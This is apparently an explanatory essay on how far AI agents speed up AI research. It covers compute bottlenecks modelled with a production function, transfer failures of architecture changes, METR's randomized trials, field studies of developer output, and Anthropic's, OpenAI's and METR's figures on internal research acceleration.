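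The agents had tuned the design on 10 of the 25 test programs. Frostbite's advantage was 6.02-fold on those 10 and 3.83-fold on the other 15, where it ranged from 1.15-fold to 23.12-fold on individual programs.

The 3.83 figure is a better guide to how Frostbite would perform on new programs. Part of the drop may be due to overfitting, in which a search exploits peculiarities of its test cases. The 15 programs might also suit this kind of chip less well. To separate the two explanations, we would need the design's results on both groups from before the agents tuned it.

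Once the agents had a basic design, they tried 58 changes and kept 37. That is a success rate of 64%, compared with 3% for Karpathy's agent, perhaps because a new design has more obvious faults than code an expert has polished. Simulating the detailed circuit is slow, so the agents tested ideas on a model of the chip that ran about 200 times faster. The model's power estimates were at first wrong by nearly 250% in the worst case, but an automatic process brought them within 5% of those from the circuit design. Without this correction, the agents could have spent a long time on changes that improved the model's estimates but not the circuit itself.

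Architect Labs says the agents started with no assumptions about chip design, but they drew on human work. They read research papers and built the Frostbite chip around interaction nets, a way of describing programs that dates from 1990. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, people chose the programs and the criteria for judging the result. Architect Labs also says no human specified that an idle section of the chip should take over work from a busy neighbour. Computer scientists have long known this technique as work stealing, so the agents may have recalled or reinvented it.

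The comparison core was also fairly simple and executed instructions strictly in order. Frostbite still has to be manufactured and tested against stronger processors before anyone can tell how good it is.

### New ideas, tuning and leading models

These systems have found both new mechanisms and better settings for old ones. Adding the missing scaling factor in nanochat repaired an existing design. ASI-Arch's designs mostly recombine known components, as many human designs do. CFDN's rule about which memory to correct first is the clearest new mechanism here, although the second memory had a precedent.

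Whether an agent fixes flaws in an existing program or invents new mechanisms affects how long the gains can continue. A program has a limited number of missing scaling factors, and after an agent has fixed them, further hours of work produce smaller gains. New mechanisms can add more settings to tune. A company that saves 11% of its training costs may not care, though, whether the saving came from an original idea.

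No leading language model is publicly known to use an overall architecture that a machine discovered. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report that anyone has adopted their designs in one. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the biggest AI companies keep most details of their architectures secret. They also have good reasons to be slow to adopt new architectures, since their software and chips are built around the Transformer, and an advantage of a point or so at 1.3 billion parameters might disappear in a much larger model.

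Automatic search can also find smaller parts of a model. In 2017 Google researchers used it to find Swish, a simple function that determines how strongly each unit in a network responds to its input. Meta's Llama models and many others use a version of Swish. But other researchers had already proposed essentially the same function by hand, so the search's main contribution was to show how well the function worked.

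AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used for Gemini, a leading model, but the change made the chips do the same calculation faster and did not change the architecture.

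## Why faster thinking does not make experiments finish sooner

A faster routine for an existing calculation, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Gemini, is easy to test by running the old and new versions, checking that the answers agree and comparing the times. A new architecture changes the calculation itself, and its quality depends on billions of numbers that training sets. No theory reliably predicts those numbers, or the trained network's scores, from the design alone, so someone has to train the network to find out how good it is.

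Training takes time because its steps have to happen in order. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained networks of 1.2 billion parameters in 44,000 steps, each of which adjusted the numbers the previous step had left. A run took about 16 hours on a machine with eight chips, or 1.3 seconds a step. At 3 billion parameters, a run took about three days on two machines. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

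A researcher who thinks faster can write the code for a change sooner but can't shorten the experiment that tests it. Suppose the change takes three days to develop and three more to test. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total from six days to 3.3, and no increase in thinking speed can cut it below three.

Extra chips help more than faster thinking. One eight-chip machine would need 13 days to train the 20 networks that Zhao and colleagues compared at 1.2 billion parameters, while 20 such machines could train them all in 16 hours. Getting below 16 hours is harder, because adding chips to a single run shortens each step only up to a point. A laboratory can therefore have too few chips to test all its ideas, and even one with plenty may still have to wait for results.

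### A formula for thinking and experiments

Economists describe how far thinking can replace experiments with a production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is research compute (the computing power available for experiments) and L is the amount of thinking, whether people or machines do it. α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution:

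σ = 1/(1−ρ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements. At σ = 0, extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels.

If α = 0.5 and K = 1, output is 1 when L = 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). Ten times as much thinking then raises output to 20/11, or about 1.82, and output stays below 2 however much thinking is added. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and ten times as much thinking raises output to (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or about 4.33. In this case, output grows without limit as thinking increases.

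| Thinking | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |

Output has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling can be very high. With α = 0.5, it is 2 times the starting output at σ = 0.5, 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. Even a thousand times the thinking gives only about 17 times the output at σ = 0.9, so returns fall off long before output nears the ceiling.

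The example also assumes that the extra thinking takes no chips away from experiments. If a laboratory moves half its research compute to running agents, K falls to 0.5, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling drops from 2 to 1. Even unlimited thinking would then get the laboratory no further than before.

### What company data say about σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research, and measured how that mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves, a company will use about six times as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, but only 41% more if σ is 0.5.

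Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes thinking a very good substitute for experiments. They then replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing by itself.

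The two versions disagree because they price experiments differently. One uses the price of a calculation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies bought far more computing per employee, as they would if computing and staff were substitutes. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of a calculation halves while training runs grow tenfold, for example, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if experiments and staff were complements.

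The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume that each company had enough research compute for a third of one full-size experiment, whatever it really had, and they accept that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio would not affect σ if it stayed the same every year, but it could if it changed over time.

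The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it. They also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation should have made no difference. And none of the four companies had ten times as much thinking with the same number of chips, so applying either estimate to a future full of AI researchers is a big extrapolation.

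Whitfill and Wu's more useful contribution is to show that the disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the limit from experiments, although the paper lists it as a possible bottleneck.

### How much faster researchers think their own projects would go

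*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers described a hypothetical company where 30 digital copies replace each employee. Each copy is as skilled as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. The supply of chips for experiments grows only as fast as before, and the copies run on separate chips.

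The researchers estimated how much faster one of their large projects would have gone, and how much faster AI as a whole would advance.

| Researcher | Own past project | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 times |

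Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thinking would not produce an enormous speed-up.

In the production function with α = 0.5, 900 times as much thinking doubles output at σ = 0.5, raises it tenfold at σ of about 0.83, and raises it 30-fold at σ = 1. If finishing a project ten times as fast counts as ten times the output, almost all the project estimates imply a σ below 1, except the third researcher's optimistic case, in which eight months of work would take two to seven days. The researchers thus expected experiments to keep the gain far below 900-fold, but several still expected a tenfold gain.

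The interviewees disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researcher 4 thought three years' worth of progress would come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth only about three times as fast. Researcher 5 expected larger gains over the longer period. One interviewee argued that once the easy improvements were gone, further ones would need more computing. Another expected a discovery on the scale of the Transformer within three to ten years, and believed abundant thinking would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

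These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' professional networks, made before today's agents existed. Forethought thinks the guesses best represent the views of researchers who already expected fairly rapid progress.

### Improvements that fail to carry over

Improvements often disappear when someone tries them elsewhere, so a laboratory can't escape the limit just by running thousands of small, short experiments. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase and compared them with a standard network of 223 million parameters on the same tasks.

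Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly minor, made the network larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Some improvements may therefore depend on details of the surrounding code. Narang and colleagues also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

Automatic searches had produced some of the ideas. The Evolved Transformer, a whole architecture found by a search, belonged to a group that generally performed poorly. But SwiGLU improved results without slowing the network. People had built it from Swish, a function found by a machine.

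Narang and colleagues varied the code and the tasks but not the size of the network. Zhao and colleagues varied the size, starting with a test of 19 more recent changes at 1.2 billion parameters. Only two were clearly better than the standard design after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 19 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, would have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success. An agent that tried 1,000 useless changes at the same 5% threshold would produce about 50 apparent successes on average. Longer searches therefore need stricter tests, which usually require more training runs.

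Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three failed to train, including one of the two earlier winners, which broke down in all three attempts. Of the nine that finished, seven helped and two did harm, just as they had at the smaller size. But their ranking changed a lot. The best change at the smaller size fell to sixth, and a combination that had been seventh came first. A small test therefore seems to predict fairly well whether a change helps, but it is a poor guide to which change helps most. Some of the reordering may be luck, since each of these nine had only one run at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues also used the same training settings for every change, so better settings might have allowed some of the failed ones to train.

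### When the benefit depends on size

An idea's benefit can also grow with the size of the training run, so a small test may undervalue it. Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a model reaches the same performance with less computing. Anson Ho and others had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain by training small networks with and without the period's main innovations.

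In these small tests, the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold saving compared with an LSTM, the leading design for text before the Transformer. Multiplying their separate savings would yield 21.7-fold, so their effects partly overlapped. Even with estimates for untested innovations included, the total stayed below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a 29th to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and found that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could account for,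 measured in logarithms so that gains that multiply can be added.

The largest network in their experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. But when they varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

If they are right, a search limited to small tests would have underrated the most valuable architectural idea of the period. It would have favoured improvements that help equally at every size, most of which reduced the computing needed by less than half. ASI-Arch tested most of its designs only as very small networks, so it could easily miss an idea that helps more at larger sizes.

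### Getting more from each experiment

The same experiments offer the best reply to this worry. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage without training a large network, by training each design at several small sizes and comparing the trends. Agents could do this for every promising idea. If a test using a thousandth of the computing power predicts the full-size result, the chips needed for one full-size run can run a thousand tests.

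Such predictions can go wrong. The 3.7-fold gain came from correcting a rule that other researchers had published in 2020, based partly on networks that were too small. The rule had led developers to use too little text for large models. Some methods may also show no benefit until a model is large enough, which leaves no trend to extend. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

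Choosing experiments better would also save computing. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations be better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. If ten of a laboratory's 100 ideas are good, and an AI system can reject two-thirds of the bad ones without losing any good ones, the laboratory can find the same ten improvements by running 40 experiments instead of 100.

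The number of experiments that prediction could avoid depends on how often they fail. Karpathy's agent succeeded so rarely that perfect prediction would have cut its runs 35-fold. The agents that designed the Frostbite chip kept most of their changes, so perfect prediction would have avoided little more than a third of their tests. Prediction could help more than this if it also picked out the few ideas with very large benefits. One interviewee suspected that a small share of experiments provides most of the value.

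Agents can also waste fewer runs by checking code before a run starts and watching the run all night. The design that failed three times at 3 billion parameters broke down each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps, so stopping promptly would have saved more than 90% of the planned computing. But companies already try most large experiments at a small size first, which catches most bugs with little computing.

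The five researchers disagreed widely about how much these changes would speed up the experimental part of a project. Their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs, from 10% to fivefold for better experimental design, and from 5% to tenfold for using smaller experiments wherever possible. They disagreed partly because they defined "bug" differently, with some including a well-coded experiment on a misguided question.

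In the production function, these improvements act like an increase in K. If AI makes every experiment twice as informative, K rises from 1 to 2, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 2 to 4. Thinking can therefore make up for a shortage of experiments only to the extent that it makes experiments more informative. If useful experiments have to grow with the models, a one-time improvement won't be enough, and researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

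### Which design work has to wait longest

Experiments slow work on existing models the least, because an agent can test a faster routine, a better prompt or new software for running agents without training a network from scratch. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with architectures, because checking the results costs less. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly thought that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, more than a lack of chips does. Fast, tireless agents should do very well at this work, though some of the possible gains are limited. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

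Karpathy's five-minute runs show that an agent can try tuning and small architectural changes very quickly. But the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that someone still has to repeat the best ones at larger sizes to find out which to keep. This confirmation can take days.

A fundamentally new architecture for a leading model takes the longest to test. Its main advantage may not appear in small networks, and its inventors may need many runs just to find settings that suit it. The final test is a training run that can last months. Chan and colleagues say that laboratories might shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but they consider it unclear how far either can go. If each new design depends on the results of the last full-size run, and a run takes three months, a laboratory can test only four designs a year, however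 fast its designers think.

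## How much AI has been measured to speed up researchers

A designer who has to wait three months for a training run gains little by writing the code for it in an hour instead of a day. The same is true of any project in which AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest alone. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

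Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 hours of the work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the 80 hours of work instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The slow part can also grow. If ten of the remaining 20 hours are spent on review, and AI's work takes twice as long to review as a person's, the project takes 38 hours and the speedup drops to 2.6-fold.

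Researchers can run randomized experiments to measure how much AI speeds up single tasks, but nobody can randomly assign AI to half of a scientific field. The evidence therefore gets weaker as studies move from individual tasks to the pace of progress in a whole field.

### METR's two trials

The most rigorous test is a randomized trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

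The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. But the sample was small, and the confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. The projects were also hard for AI to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards, and were already very familiar to the programmers.

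The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do for a programmer, since the models are several generations old. Its finding about self-assessment is still relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity. The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

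In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% decrease in time to a 9% increase for the returning programmers, and from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

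METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

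Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 27% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

It was also hard to time the work, because programmers who ran several agents at once often did something else while they waited and couldn't easily tell how long any one task had taken. The trial therefore worked worst for the people who used parallel agents most, and these are the people the argument from tirelessness is about.

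One reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. It used assumptions that favour a high figure, to see how much selection could matter. These estimates are still far below the gains AI companies report, but a reanalysis can't include tasks that programmers never submitted.

### A company that tried to double its output

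Field studies observe people in their normal jobs, so they avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI. But the people in these studies choose when and how much to use AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

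The company hit its target after ten months. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI didn't cause all of that, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues had records on 802 developers going back to January 2024. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while developers whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24, the estimated gain from AI is 1.25-fold, not 1.5-fold.

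He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the usage levels of April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is quite uncertain. When they estimated a single average effect for the whole period, their basic method gave 42%, but two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. They think the stricter methods understate the gain because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time instead of to AI.

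The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This makes METR's 2025 result less surprising, because the programmers in that study worked on large, mature projects.

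The developers' use of AI grew far more than their output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, for 1.7 times as many pull requests.

Review came under heavy strain. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

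| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would not detect code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years. The company may also have avoided the limit on overall speedup described by Amdahl's law only by doing less of the work that AI didn't speed up.

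### From code to software that people use

A pull request is an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to finished software. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The figures below show the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

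| What they counted | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The same people using the same tools became 17 times as productive according to one row of the table and 1.3 times as productive according to another. Each step towards a release needs more human judgement than the last, and the gain shrinks with each step.

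Demirer and colleagues estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the production function for thinking and experiments, with equal weights on the two inputs, σ = 0.25 would mean that an unlimited supply of the first input raises output by only 26%. That figure gives an idea of how much the scarcer input limits output. It isn't a forecast, because their model has several stages and lets AI help at more than one.

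They also counted new apps in four large marketplaces. Developers released many more than before on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat more on Google Play, and about as many as before on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either most of the extra apps aren't very good, or people need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

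People may adopt an AI tool just as they are about to start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity, but matching can't account for what developers were planning to do next. If some of this bias remains, the true gain in releases is even smaller than the measured one.

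The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of the functions in the United States, but the estimated increase in code contributions was only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes evidently replaces code that people would have written anyway.

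### Scientists outside the AI companies

Across science as a whole, researchers mostly have to measure the speedup by counting papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by about 5% with AI adoption.

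The threefold difference can't be read as a threefold speed-up, because scientists with more money, larger teams and more ambition are probably also more likely to use AI, and they would have published more without it. The papers also go back decades, so "AI" here mostly means older machine-learning methods used to analyse data, not agents. The narrowing of topics is some evidence for the "monoculture" that Messeri and Crockett worry about, since a tool that works best where data are plentiful will draw people to those areas.

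In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics there, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper reported that a company had introduced an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more new materials. Many earlier articles about AI and science cite the 44% figure, but it should carry no weight.

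### What Anthropic reports about itself

A speed-up in AI research should appear first at AI companies, because their staff have the newest models and few limits on using them. But the companies choose which figures to publish.

In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. A late-2025 survey of 132 engineers found a 50% increase, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* reports that technical workers in an early-2026 METR survey thought AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable.

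If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much as the programmers in METR's first trial, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error, but Anthropic also believes the true figure was somewhat lower than four. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticized an Anthropic risk report partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

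Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Demirer and colleagues' data suggests the company is right, since it shows a much smaller increase in releases than in lines of code.

Some of the extra output is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have given someone four years to do it, so the fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable but didn't put the company four years ahead of schedule.

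The most striking figure comes from a test Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

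This is strong evidence that Claude has become very good at a task with a clear score, but not that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. Anthropic points out that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Experts have already worked on a company's real training code for years. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organization Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at this level.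 Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's index, built from internal records such as Slack messages, measures who does the work, not how much time anyone saves. If Claude's 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be higher because AI also helps with most of the other 74%, or lower because people still spend some time supervising Claude's 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

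### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as an AI system that does clearly specified research work "under human direction", including work that would take an experienced person several days.

The phrase "under human direction" is an important part of that definition, because over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. So the intern can do a few days' work, but someone usually has to supervise it.

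OpenAI also found that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Over a five-day week, that averages 124 agent-hours per researcher, about three-quarters of the 168 hours that one agent running around the clock would work.

AI use varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, while the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, and planning made up a tiny part of what they wrote. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came.

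Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company had far more chips by then, so AI may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster its research advances as a whole, and says the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

### METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled

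The most direct evidence so far on the pace of progress comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The data covered training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR's staff also interviewed Anthropic employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times that rate.

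METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives a hypothetical example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled. The estimated pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate measures how fast test scores rise, so we can't infer from it how much time each team saves or when the next model will appear.

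A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Thomas notes that Anthropic's methods, data and organization may also have improved over the same period. There is no way to observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

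The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's, at least 1.5 times in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. Globaia attributes most of the gap between METR's figure and the 1.7 estimate to newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that argument harder to defend.

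METR lists several reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. More seriously, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before publication, saying it could help other AI developers. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

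Even so, this estimate deserves more weight than the company's surveys. METR had published the least favorable result in the field, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees, in informal Slack polls, estimated their own speed-up in October at up to 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little thought and partly because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

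The doubling looks small compared with the amount of machine labour behind it. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Counting only hours, that equals the work of 126,000 people with 40-hour-a-week jobs, far more than the company employs.

### How all these figures can be true

These results can both be right, partly because they come from different dates and settings. The programmers in the study that found a 19% slowdown used early-2025 models on large codebases they knew very well. Anthropic's staff used much better models a year or more later, often on newer code.

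The rest of the difference comes mostly from what people count. The following project is invented, but it shows how an eightfold gain and a much smaller one can describe the same work:

| Part of the project | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 5 |
| Choosing what to try and interpreting results | 15 | 15 |
| Reviewing and coordinating | 10 | 15 |
| Waiting for experiments | 35 | 35 |
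| Total | 100 | 70 |

The researcher writes code eight times as fast, but the project finishes only 1.4 times as fast. The researcher's working time, excluding waiting, falls from 65 hours to 35. Someone who fills the waiting time with other projects can therefore complete about 1.9 times as many projects in a year, provided the laboratory has enough chips to run the extra experiments without queueing.

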